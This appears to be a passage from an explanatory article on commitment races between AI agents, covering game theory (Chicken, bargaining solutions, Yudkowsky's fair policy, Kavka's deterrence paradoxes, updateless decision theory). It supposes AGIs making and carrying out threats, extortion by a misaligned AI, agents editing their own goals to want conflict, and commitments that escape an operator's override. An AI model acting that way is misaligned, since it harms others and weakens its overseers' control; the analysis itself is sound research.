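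The agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully, when they are most likely to choose a bad commitment. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or leave it for the other. Both do better if they let the pot grow for a long time, but each wants to take the larger share just before the other does. Similarly, agents in a commitment race would collectively benefit from learning more about the world and each other, but each can gain by committing a little earlier.

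Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is greatest in what he calls acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate base their decisions on predictions of each other's reasoning. Many others may be observing an agent's thoughts, so it can't bluff, and the longer it thinks before committing, the more chances they have to influence it. A self-modifying agent might respond by becoming updateless, which he likens to making many commitments at once.

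In his example of how this could go wrong, two AGIs each resolve early on to punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is, and when they meet many years later they are locked into a war, though neither set out to exploit anyone. The example shows that commitments made purely in self-defence can clash as badly as threats do.

### Would capable agents be so foolish?

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent may commit badly, because it has to weigh its motive to think for longer against its motive to commit as soon as possible, and so will commit much earlier than would otherwise be best. One objection is that an AGI would presumably foresee this and choose a better commitment, since even a human reader can think of adding "unless the other side has already committed". Kokotajlo replies that when the agent commits, it may not yet be as wise as the people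 raising the objection, and that even if it is wiser, it may make mistakes they haven't thought of.

How well this reply works depends on how long the thinking takes. An AGI might need almost no time to find an exception as simple as the one for earlier commitments, but it would need longer to work out which exceptions others could exploit. For example, an agent that yields to any earlier commitment gives everyone it meets a reason to commit before it does.

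Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an AGI which falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but doesn't think people should count on it. The calculations for Chicken suggest that even entirely competent agents can crash. A driver who commits 19% of the time isn't making a mistake, because each driver is doing as well as possible given what the other does.

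A more serious difficulty is that capable agents may not be consequentialists in his sense. If A knows that B will dare against anyone who has committed to daring, A has no reason to commit, because doing so would get it −9. But B's disposition is a conditional commitment, and it protects B only if A learns of it before committing. If A has already committed, B will dare too and they will crash. The disposition works best when most agents have it and everyone knows they do, because then nobody expects to gain by committing early.

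*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed a different defence, in which an agent resists the influence of others by not simulating them until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a more modest claim instead, that the scheme could keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into a disaster. Refusing to simulate others does protect an agent from their influence, but in Chicken it is also how both drivers come to commit in ignorance of each other.

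### Does the other driver have to see it?

Like the incumbent's penalty, a driver's commitment is useless if the other side doesn't know about it in time. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even a slight chance that the other side misreads the commitment eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller (1998) give a small example in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. A leader chooses S or C. A follower receives a report of that choice and then also chooses S or C. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

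| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to match the leader. If the report is always correct, the leader chooses S, the follower matches it and the leader gets 4.80. If they chose at the same time, the leader would choose C, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and would get only 3.20. Being able to commit visibly to S therefore gains the leader 1.60.

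Now suppose the report is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader chooses S, the follower treats a report of C as an error and ignores it. But then the leader can switch to C and collect 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to choose S. In the only equilibrium without randomness, both choose C, as they would if the follower had seen nothing.

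In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens replied that this depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. Huck and Müller's example has such an equilibrium, in which the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to be right or wrong, and a follower who receives one responds with S about half the time. With the payoffs above, the leader expects about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect reports. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996), Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger show more generally that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, small errors always leave an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes that backward induction would allow with perfect observation.

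Huck and Müller tested this on students in Berlin, who played the game for money against a new opponent in each round. The table shows how many leaders committed to S.

| Reliability of the report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

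With unreliable reports, more leaders committed as they gained experience, the opposite of what Bagwell's result would suggest. Followers mostly treated the report as the leader's actual choice, and chose C after only 16 of the 212 unreliable reports of S. Huck and Müller suspect that the leaders with perfect reports got bored, which would explain why the number who committed didn't rise.

The students' behaviour is weaker evidence about agents that reason more strictly than people do. Morgan and Várdy found in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that a small cost of observing the leader can also destroy the value of commitment in many standard games, since a follower who is sure what the leader did won't pay to look. The value returned when they allowed for imperfectly rational players. Even for strict reasoners, though, the result depends on how the follower observes the leader. *Sequential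 Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower in a contest pay for more or less precise information and finds an equilibrium, again with randomness, in which commitment keeps its full value.

Unlike Huck and Müller's game, Chicken has two equilibria without randomness when the drivers choose at the same time, and both survive small errors in observation. In one, A dares and B swerves, so A can still win by committing first. In the other, B is certain that A will swerve, so B dares and treats any report that A has committed to daring as an error. If A does commit, they crash. A can therefore still get the result it wants when observation is unreliable, but it can't be sure of doing so.

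B does better to swerve if the chance that A dares is above 1/6. If reports are right 99% of the time, a report that A has committed is enough to make B swerve, unless B previously thought the chance of that was below 1 in 496. Commitments in Chicken should therefore usually remain effective despite small errors of observation. Long delays are more dangerous, because a driver who hears nothing until after committing can't react.

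B could also put on a blindfold to avoid seeing whether A has thrown out the steering wheel. A then gains nothing by throwing it out, but A has to know about the blindfold before throwing out the wheel, or the two drivers may crash anyway. The blindfold is itself a commitment, and the drivers could just as easily race to put one on.

### How firm and how fast?

In Chicken, commitments that sometimes fail can be more dangerous than unbreakable ones. Suppose each commitment has a 50% chance of failing, for instance because an AI agent's operator may step in and restore the agent's freedom to choose. Each driver finds out whether their own commitment has failed, but not whether the other's has.

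A driver who has waited still swerves on seeing a commitment, because the 50% chance that it holds is well above the 1/6 at which swerving becomes the better choice. The committed driver therefore gets 5, as before. If both have committed, a driver whose commitment fails will swerve, and each gets 0 on average instead of −9. Because a clash is now much less harmful, both drivers commit far more often, 70% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. Each driver's expected payoff falls from 2.35 to 1.5, and the probability of a crash rises from 5.4% to 12.5%.

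This isn't a reason for operators to make their agents' commitments unbreakable, because commitments that almost always failed wouldn't influence anyone, and the drivers would be back in ordinary Chicken. The dangerous commitments are firm enough to intimidate the other side but loose enough to seem worth the risk. An operator's ability to override an agent could produce such commitments if others expected the override to work only some of the time.

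How fast an agent can commit matters relative to how fast others can learn of the commitment. A firm that builds a factory to deter competitors takes months to do so, and the competitors will probably notice the construction before they can finish factories of their own. An AI agent might change its own code in seconds, while others could need much longer to verify the change. They may make their own commitments in the meantime. Faster agents won't necessarily clash more often if verification also speeds up, but it might not.

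### A delay before commitments bind

The boomerang protocol is a proposal to give agents time to find out about each other's commitments before it is too late to back out of their own. The name comes from the idea that a steering wheel thrown out of the window would fly back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

The protocol needs a shared registry, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, to establish when each agent published its commitment. Each commitment then goes through a fixed waiting period, during which the agent can still withdraw it. Nobody must be able to shorten this period, or agents would race to do that instead.

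Before the period ends, each owner decides whether to keep the commitment and sends the registry a hash of the decision. A hash is a string of characters computed from the decision so that nobody can work backwards from it. The owner reveals the decision only after the period has ended, and the registry checks that it matches the hash. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the owner has a strong reason to keep the decision secret.

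An agent may make its decision depend on another's only if its own waiting period ends later, so when the periods are equally long, only the agent that publishes second can react to the other. Suppose each period lasts one minute. A publishes a commitment to dare after one second, and B publishes the same commitment a second later, before seeing A's. With ordinary commitments they would crash. Under the protocol, B can seal the decision "withdraw if A doesn't". A has no reason to back down, so it keeps its commitment and gets 5, and B withdraws, swerves and gets 1.

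A further rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. If A withdraws, B can offer it something better than winning the race, which A can refuse. B can also let A make its decision conditional on B honoring the offer. Without this rule, A would have to give up its advantage first and trust B to keep its word.

The protocol doesn't remove the race to publish first, since winning it still means a payoff of 5 rather than 1. But the designer aims for a single race at the start, with nothing urgent afterwards. The agents can publish without much thought because they can examine the consequences during the waiting period.

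A second race can arise over sealing the decisions. An agent that seals immediately after publishing hints that it won't withdraw, since an agent that might withdraw would probably want to wait and learn more. Each agent then wants to seal before the other to look more determined. The proposed remedy is to forbid sealing until part of the waiting period has passed. Another problem is that an agent could announce its decision publicly and have a trustworthy third party seal it and keep the details secret. Nobody else could then prove what the sealed decision was and cancel it, but they might believe the announcement. The protocol has no agreed remedy for this.

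The protocol also can't help if B ignores the rules of the game. B could decide to dare unconditionally, hoping to scare A or to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. This is still possible under the protocol, but less attractive, because B knows that A goes first and can't react to B's decision.

The hardest problem is getting agents to use the registry. An agent that expects to be first would rather make an immediate, irrevocable commitment elsewhere if doing so is just as easy and credible. The registry would have to be so widely used, or outside commitments so heavily penalised, that committing elsewhere wasn't worthwhile.

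Judging by the payoffs, agents should agree to the protocol early, if at all. If each driver has an even chance of publishing first, each can expect 3 under the protocol, compared with 2.35 in the symmetric equilibrium without it. A driver who knows that the other is faster can expect only 1 under the protocol, and would rather take the 5.4% risk of a crash.

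## Two agents with different ideas of a fair split

Unlike the drivers in Chicken, who know that one of them has to give way, the two AGIs in Kokotajlo's example have only resolved to punish bullies, and each thinks its own demands are fair. *The Commitment Races problem* suggests that one AGI might regard any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its limit. Both are standard rules in economics for dividing the gains from an agreement.

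### Two solutions to one problem

A bargaining problem specifies which pairs of payoffs the players could reach by agreement and what each gets if they fail to agree. Suppose both get 0 without an agreement. If player 1 gets *x*, player 2 can get up to 1 as long as *x* is at most 0.5. Above that, up to player 1's maximum of 1, player 2 can get at most 2(1 − *x*), which falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 that player 1 gains.

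The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains over disagreement. Here the product is 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 0.5, so player 1 gets 0.5 and player 2 gets 1. (John Nash proposed this rule in 1950. It is a different idea from the Nash equilibrium.)

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get from any agreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In this example, each player could get at most 1, so their payoffs must be equal. Setting *x* equal to 2(1 − *x*) gives each player 2/3.

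Player 2 can defend the Nash solution with two of Nash's principles. The first is that doubling or halving one player's numbers shouldn't change the agreement, because payoffs have no natural unit. The second is that removing options the players wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change it either. In a larger problem, player 2 could get up to 2, and the best possible agreements would lie on a straight line from (0, 2) to (1, 0). If we halve player 2's numbers, the players are in identical positions, so each should get half of its maximum. In the original units, that is 0.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The real problem is the same except that player 2 can't get more than 1. The agreement at (0.5, 1) is still available, so by the second principle it should still be the fair one.

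Player 1 can answer, as Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky did in 1975, that the missing options matter. The most player 2 can get has fallen from 2 to 1, yet the Nash solution still gives player 2 that full amount, while player 1 gets only half of the most it could get. Both positions are reasonable, and neither argument refutes the other.

### When the demands clash

In the Nash demand game, both players state their demands at the same time. If some agreement can satisfy both demands, each player gets what it demanded; otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. The table shows the payoffs when each player demands its share under one of the two solutions, with player 1's payoff first.

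| | Player 2 demands 1 (Nash) | Player 2 demands 2/3 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 1/2 (Nash) | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 2/3 |
| Player 1 demands 2/3 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 0, 0 | 2/3, 2/3 |

If each insists on the solution that favours it, both get nothing. As in Chicken, the game has two equilibria without randomness, and each player prefers a different one. Player 1 does better by insisting on 2/3 if it thinks player 2 has less than a 1/4 chance of insisting on 1. Player 2 does better by insisting on 1 if it thinks player 1 has less than a 1/3 chance of insisting on 2/3. Agents that have mostly dealt with others who share their standard could easily be that confident that the other won't insist.

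The demand game doesn't favour either standard. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that any pair of demands that exactly uses up what is available is an equilibrium. When the players are dividing a sum of money, both demanding all of it is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by asking for less alone. In 1953 Nash added uncertainty to the game to support his own solution. Schelling thought that uncertainty about the other side's demand would instead create a serious risk of impasse.

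Chlaß and Miettinen gave pairs of people €12 to divide. The basic version was an ultimatum game, in which one person proposed a split and the other could only accept or refuse it. A refusal left the proposer with €2 and the responder with nothing. In a second version, the responder could first make a binding, visible commitment to a minimum share. A self-interested responder should have demanded €10, but most asked for about half the money. In a third version, both people could commit at the same time, and both sides' commitments clustered around an even split. After some practice, almost all pairs in the second and third versions reached agreement, while refusals remained common in the basic one.

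The ability to commit needn't cause conflict if people agree on what is fair. If they are dividing €12, an even split is an obvious candidate. Two AI systems with different goals and training may not find any split so obvious.

### Why rational bargainers can fail to agree

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, showed that bargainers with no attachment to fairness can also reach an impasse, even if each is doing as well as it can. His bargainers announce demands before they know the penalty for backing down. If the demands clash, each privately learns its own penalty and decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. Crawford found that some risk of impasse is unavoidable in equilibrium if large penalties are unlikely.

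The reason is easiest to see in a slightly simpler version from *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011). Suppose A and B have 10 to divide. Each has a 20% chance of being stuck, meaning that it would lose more than the whole 10 by backing down. Otherwise, it loses nothing by backing down. If only one player backs down, it gets what the other offered. If both do, each gets the other's offer plus half of what is left. The table shows their expected payoffs, with A's first, if each player backs down whenever it isn't stuck.

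| | B demands 5 | B demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 5 | 5, 5 | 4.32, 5.28 |
| A demands 6 | 5.28, 4.32 | 4.8, 4.8 |

If B demands 5, A does better by demanding 6. There is a 16% chance that A is stuck and B isn't, in which case A gets 6. If A isn't stuck, it gets at least the 5 that B offered. But 4% of the time both are stuck, and they get nothing. B has the same reason to demand 6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 4.8 on average instead of 5.

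Dutta proves that, if *q* is each player's chance of being stuck, there is always an equilibrium in which they reach an impasse with probability *q*². If *q* is below 1/2, every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher result in 2008. In their model, each bargainer can attempt a commitment at a small cost, and it holds with a fixed probability *q* regardless of the demand. Demanding less therefore helps only if it makes the two demands compatible. If B has demanded all 10, A will get nothing whenever B's commitment holds. A might as well demand all 10 too, since that gets A the most if A's commitment holds and B's fails. Both therefore demand everything, and they fail to agree with probability *q*², which is 25% if commitments hold half the time and 81% if they hold nine times in ten. If commitments never fail, either side may get everything,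 or there may be a high probability of conflict.

These results depend on what makes backing down hard. Dutta also considers costs of backing down that can take any value in a range and that both players learn almost exactly before deciding whether to give in. A higher demand leaves less for the other side, which makes it less willing to concede. If the players face the same cost, each wants to make the smaller demand, and impasse disappears. Chlaß and Miettinen report that when the costs are known from the start and backing down is a choice, commitments typically affect only who gets more.

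Bargainers who start with incompatible demands can also reach agreement over time. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random, and the bargainers agree once one side's commitment lapses. They lose time rather than the whole surplus, and the terms are more equal if commitments wear off faster. Dutta finds in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* that bargainers agree immediately if they can be relied on to renegotiate a wasteful outcome.

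An AI agent's commitment could resemble either kind. A rule that its operator can relax, but only at some loss, is like a politician's promise to voters, which is embarrassing but possible to break. Code that nobody can change is closer to the all-or-nothing commitments that produce impasse in these models.

### Refusing just often enough

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He proposes a different response and explains it with an ultimatum game. Suppose A and B have 10 to divide, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. B demands 6, but A thinks 5 each is fair.

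B has an incentive to demand more than 5 if A always accepts, but if A always refuses, even a small, honest disagreement about fairness leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky's policy is to accept a demand for 6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. B can then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to ask for 5. The same calculation gives a refusal rate for any unfair demand.

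| B demands | A accepts just under | B expects just under | A expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% of the time | 5 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0 |

When B makes an unfair demand, A does worse by following the policy than by accepting. If B demands 6, A can get 4 for certain by accepting, but only 3.33 on average under the policy. The policy therefore makes sense only if A adopts it before seeing the demand. A also ignores whether B can still back down, so B can't do better by committing first.

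The policy also limits the damage when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks its fair share is 6 out of 10. When B demands 6, A thinks B deserves only 4, so A accepts slightly less than 4/6, or 2/3, of the time. On average they lose about a third of the surplus instead of all of it. The loss is about 18% if each thinks its fair share is 5.5, and about 57% if each thinks it is 7.

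The same policy would make the conflict between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions less damaging. If player 2 demands 1, player 1 thinks 2/3 would have been a fair share for player 2, so it accepts about 2/3 of the time. Player 2 then expects about 2/3 and player 1 about 1/3. If player 1 instead demands 2/3, player 2 thinks 1/2 would have been a fair share for player 1, so it accepts about 3/4 of the time and each expects about 1/2. Either result is much better for both players than the 0 they would get if each insisted on its own solution.

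In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) builds a similar penalty into a formal model. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always increases the risk that talks will break down. For two identical players, an equal split is the only equilibrium. But Rasmusen assumes that toughness carries this risk, whereas Yudkowsky's agent has to create it by refusing.

### Who decides what is fair?

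Yudkowsky's formula requires a fair share as an input, and it works just as well with a selfish one. Suppose A decides that it deserves 9 out of 10. It will then accept a demand for 5 only about one time in five, so that demand is worth about 1 to B on average. If B is a consequentialist and knows this, it will ask for only 1, and A will get the other 9 without making an explicit threat.

This trick fails against an opponent with the same policy and a more moderate standard of fairness. If A demands 9 from an agent that thinks 5 is fair, A gets just under 5 on average. So the policy protects agents that adopt it, but it doesn't stop them from exploiting agents that haven't.

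DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls Yudkowsky's proposal the "Fair Policy" and argues that it solves the problem only under one of two assumptions. One is that almost every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the policy. DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect this if the agents have to commit before they can communicate. Even agents that share a theory of rational decision-making may frame the problem differently or rely on different evidence about each other. They may also have learned to bargain among different populations, and the best way to bargain depends on which agents they expect to meet.

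The other assumption is that the opponent will respond to the policy in its own best interest. DiGiovanni asks why A should be confident that B will do this when A itself refuses to adapt to B's demands. B may reason the same way and refuse to adapt to A.

Yudkowsky has another proposal for agents whose standards differ. Each side starts with the split it considers fair. If they disagree, each moves to offers that are worse for itself and also slightly worse for the other side, until their offers meet. Suppose each side thinks its fair share of 10 is 6, and for every 1 that a side gives up, its offer to the other shrinks by 0.1. Their offers meet when each gets about 3.8, which loses about a quarter of the surplus. Exaggerating leaves a side worse off. If A starts by asking for 7, it gets about 3.7 instead of 3.8, and B gets about 2.7.

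DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure would work if both sides agreed to it, but doubts that they always would. In his example, Friendly, an AI with good values, faces Clippy, a misaligned AI. Clippy is confident that Friendly would rather back down than fight. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly has less to fear from disagreement and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise that the procedure won't raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure. DiGiovanni thinks such a promise may be harder to verify than most.

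### If the other side has already committed

Kokotajlo agrees with much of what Yudkowsky says. An agent that turns down a certain 4 for a gamble worth 3.33 isn't a consequentialist in his narrow sense, and he expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these situations well. He is less sure that people will build such agents. Under the standard accounts of rationality, each player should choose the best response to what the others do. Developers might design an AGI on that principle, or the AGI might learn it early because the principle works well in many situations, especially those without other agents. By the time the AGI could change how it reasons, it might already be in a commitment race.

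But Kokotajlo also sees reasons for optimism. If many agents refuse to be exploited, bullying wastes resources and may provoke others to join forces against the bully. Agents are also unlikely to start out as pure consequentialists unless someone designs them that way, and they may learn defences against exploitation. He thinks AGIs would most likely squabble, settle on some norms and form a stable society, but he still considers the risk too high to ignore. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution should have and doesn't know how to derive one from first principles.

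The refusal rate needed to deter B from demanding 6 depends on the share of targets that B expects to always give in. If B knows that it is facing Yudkowsky's policy, a refusal rate of one in six is just enough to make the demand unprofitable. If half of all targets always give in and B can't tell which ones, the others have to refuse a third of the time to bring B's average down to 5. If more than five in six always give in, B profits from demanding 6 even if all the rest refuse every time.

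B may therefore commit to an aggressive demand without making any mistake, if it believes, before it learns whom it is facing, that enough others will give in. DiGiovanni doesn't expect this to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he doesn't think the Fair Policy justifies being sure of it. Some AGIs may have such unusual values or beliefs that they consider the risk of a fight worth taking.

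### When refusal brings harm

In the ultimatum game, A's worst outcome is getting nothing. Suppose B instead threatens an attack that would give A a payoff of −30 and B a payoff of −3. To keep B's expected payoff below 5, A now has to accept a demand for 6 slightly less than 8/9 of the time. A can refuse less often than before because B also loses when it carries out the attack. But each refusal hurts A so much that its expected payoff is only about 0.2, compared with 4 if it always gives in.

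In plain extortion, B has no legitimate claim to anything, so under the formula its fair share is 0 and A should never give in. A threatener that knows this in advance gains nothing by making the threat. One that has already committed, expecting its victims to give in, may carry out the threat anyway. Kokotajlo concedes that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, but others may still hurt it badly.

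Threats of harm can also distort the standard of fairness. Both bargaining solutions measure each player's gains relative to what happens if the players disagree. If they have 10 to divide and each gets 0 if they disagree, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. If B can credibly threaten to leave A with −4 while still getting 0 itself, the Nash solution gives B 7 and A only 3. An agent that measured gains from the threatened outcome would reward B for the threat and consider the result fair. To avoid this, it has to measure gains from the default outcome, which is what would have happened without the threat. The two sides may disagree about that as well.

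### A solution and its retraction

Yudkowsky's agent refuses unfair demands but doesn't try to hurt the other side. The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, which advised agents not to simulate each other before committing, also proposed a form of punishment. In its example, two superintelligences each commit to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If each commits to 49%, there is no conflict, and they can divide the remaining 2% using backup commitments.

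If each agent commits to 51%, each leaves only 49% for the other and destroys anything the other takes beyond that. Each also destroys half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment increases the other agent's shortfall, so the other punishes more. Their shares drop from 49% to 48%, then to 47.5%, and eventually settle at 47%. Their demands exceed the total by two points, and they lose six points between them, which is bad but not disastrous.

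The extra punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could commit to 70% in the hope that the other wanted only 30%, and it would risk nothing by trying. If the other turned out to want 51%, the greedy agent would still get 49%, as much as it could have got with a modest commitment.

The scheme relies on the two sides having similar ideas of what is fair. If each commits to 60%, the same rule leaves each with 20%, so they destroy 60% of the pie. Under Yudkowsky's policy, they would lose about a third of it on average. The essay argues that superintelligences wouldn't misjudge each other so badly, but that is close to assuming they have already solved the problem in Kokotajlo's example.

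A day after publishing the essay, the author put the chance that the solution worked at 75%. Three days later, the author told a commenter about the potentially fatal flaw, which concerns "rocks with ultimatums", agents that have made a demand and can no longer respond to anything. An agent could gain by adding an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to any agent that became a rock before learning of the exception. This avoids a damaging fight without encouraging anyone to become a rock, because the exception excludes those who knew about it. But if agents reason like this, becoming a rock benefits those who do it without knowing that it will, and the commitment race may return.

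The commenter had argued that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If agents often disguised themselves as rocks to get their way, others would learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might be right, but only if the agents that become rocks can anticipate the refusal. Simple agents might not be able to simulate a superintelligence, though they might grasp enough of its reasoning to be deterred. The author became less certain that commitment races resolve fairly.

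## An agent that fixes its policy in advance

Like a threat to start a price war, a policy of refusing unfair demands works only if the agent adopts it before the other side moves, and it may later require the agent to harm itself for no further gain. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational agent would carry out such a commitment. AI safety researchers have taken up the question because an AI system might settle its policy once and then follow it without reconsidering. They disagree about whether this would end commitment races or only start them earlier.

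### A threat that has already failed

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation, N, that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and keep them from dominating the postwar world. But Kavka supposes it would also kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. By then there is nothing left to deter, and N has overwhelming reasons not to retaliate.

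Kavka drew several paradoxes from this case. It may be right for N to form the intention to retaliate, because this will very likely prevent a catastrophe, even though retaliating would be wrong. This conflicts with the common view that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Also, a rational and good agent can't form the intention, because it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and it can't sincerely intend something it knows it won't do. To protect its people, such an agent might have to make itself less rational or less good.

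Kavka later removed the moral side of the problem with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, you are paid in the morning and keep the money even if you then decide not to drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention, however much you want the money.

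### From a rational intention to a rational act

David Gauthier answered in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that forming an intention and acting on it are either both rational or both irrational. In the entry game, an incumbent gains by sincerely intending to fight if this deters more than a third of entrants. According to Gauthier, fighting is then rational even against an entrant who comes in anyway, because it is part of the plan that gave the incumbent the best prospects. An incumbent that planned to reconsider after entry would never have had the intention or its benefits.

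David Lewis disagreed, arguing in *Devil's Bargains* (1984) that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and still wrong to carry it out. He thought this was true only in special cases, since forming the intention might be too risky or unlikely to succeed. On his view, the benefit of having been disposed to retaliate is no reason to retaliate now.

Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share an island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so the other has to work as his slave. The slave then makes himself into someone who ignores all threats. This is sensible because nobody gains by threatening such a person. But the bomb's owner forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational for the slave to acquire the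 disposition but not to act on it when he knew what would happen.

In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two attempts to show that drinking the toxin is rational. The first treats the intention to drink as a promise to oneself, and Levy denies that it is one. The second is Gauthier's argument from self-interest, which Levy argues doesn't show that the rationality of intending to drink makes drinking rational too.

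Gauthier later retreated. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he asked whether carrying out a plan would leave the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. A promise can pass this test. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 30 for mutual friendliness and 20 for mutual aggression, a player whose promise won the other's cooperation gets 30 by keeping it. Breaking it would bring 50, but 30 is still more than the 20 the player would have got without promising. A failed threat doesn't pass, because the incumbent gets 1 by fighting and would have had 4 if it had never threatened anyone.

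This avoids requiring a pointless war, but an entrant that knows the incumbent reasons this way has no reason to fear one. A policy of refusing threats has the same problem. If a threatener ignores the policy and attacks, the target is worse off than if it had been willing to give in, so under the revised test it should abandon the policy just when someone challenges it.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that neither version of Gauthier's theory supports the conclusion Gauthier wanted, and that both end up agreeing with the standard theory that fulfilling threats or assurances is irrational. In his view, a consistent theory could recommend intending to fulfil a threat or assurance only if the agent first changed its aims so that fulfilling it would serve the new ones. People usually can't change their aims at will. An AI agent that could edit its own goals might make itself want to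 fight, like the tough chain store that entrants had reason to fear.

### How a target decides after the threat arrives

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, counting everything the choice would be evidence for. Suppose a threatener has bound itself to do 10 units of harm to a target unless the target makes a concession that would leave the target 3 units worse off.

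A target that follows causal decision theory compares a loss of 3 from giving in with a loss of 10 from refusing, and gives in. A target that follows evidential decision theory also gives in. Before the threat, it would have been glad to learn that it was the sort of agent that refuses, since that would have been evidence that fewer threateners would threaten it. Once it has seen the threat, refusing is only evidence that it will lose 10.

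An updateless agent compares whole policies from the standpoint it had before it knew whether anyone would threaten it. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he pays you $1,000 only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $1,000 minus half of $100, or $450. After heads, an ordinary causal or evidential agent sees only a loss of $100 and keeps its money. An updateless agent pays, because paying is part of the policy that looked best before the toss.

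The same reasoning can lead an updateless target to refuse a threat. If enough threateners would leave a known refuser alone, refusing is the better policy, and the target follows it even when someone threatens it anyway. It doesn't need a contract or penalty to make it stick to this policy, because it doesn't reconsider which act is best after being threatened. To be deterred, threateners still have to know or predict how the target will respond, and proving that to them is a separate problem.

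*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a causal agent can get the same protection by binding itself beforehand. If a threat arrives that no earlier commitment covers, the causal agent gives in, while the updateless agent works out which policy it would have chosen and follows it. However, a causal agent may still refuse if it thinks it may be a simulation the threatener is running to predict the real target, because refusing could then cause the threatener to leave the real target alone.

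DiGiovanni sees no clear pressure in AI training towards updateless agents, because causal agents that can commit need not do worse than updateless ones. He adds that some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a system by rewarding its successful actions, favour causal behaviour even in problems where other agents predict what the system will do.

### When refusing is the better policy

Suppose every threatener would threaten a target that is known to give in. A share *r* of them would leave a known refuser alone, and the rest threaten everyone and carry out their threats. A policy of giving in always costs the target 3. A policy of refusal costs nothing against the first group and 10 against the second, so its expected cost is

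10(1 − *r*).

This is less than 3 only if *r* is greater than 0.7.

| Share of threateners that leave refusers alone (*r*) | Expected cost of refusing | Cost of giving in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 3 |
| 100% | 0 | 3 |

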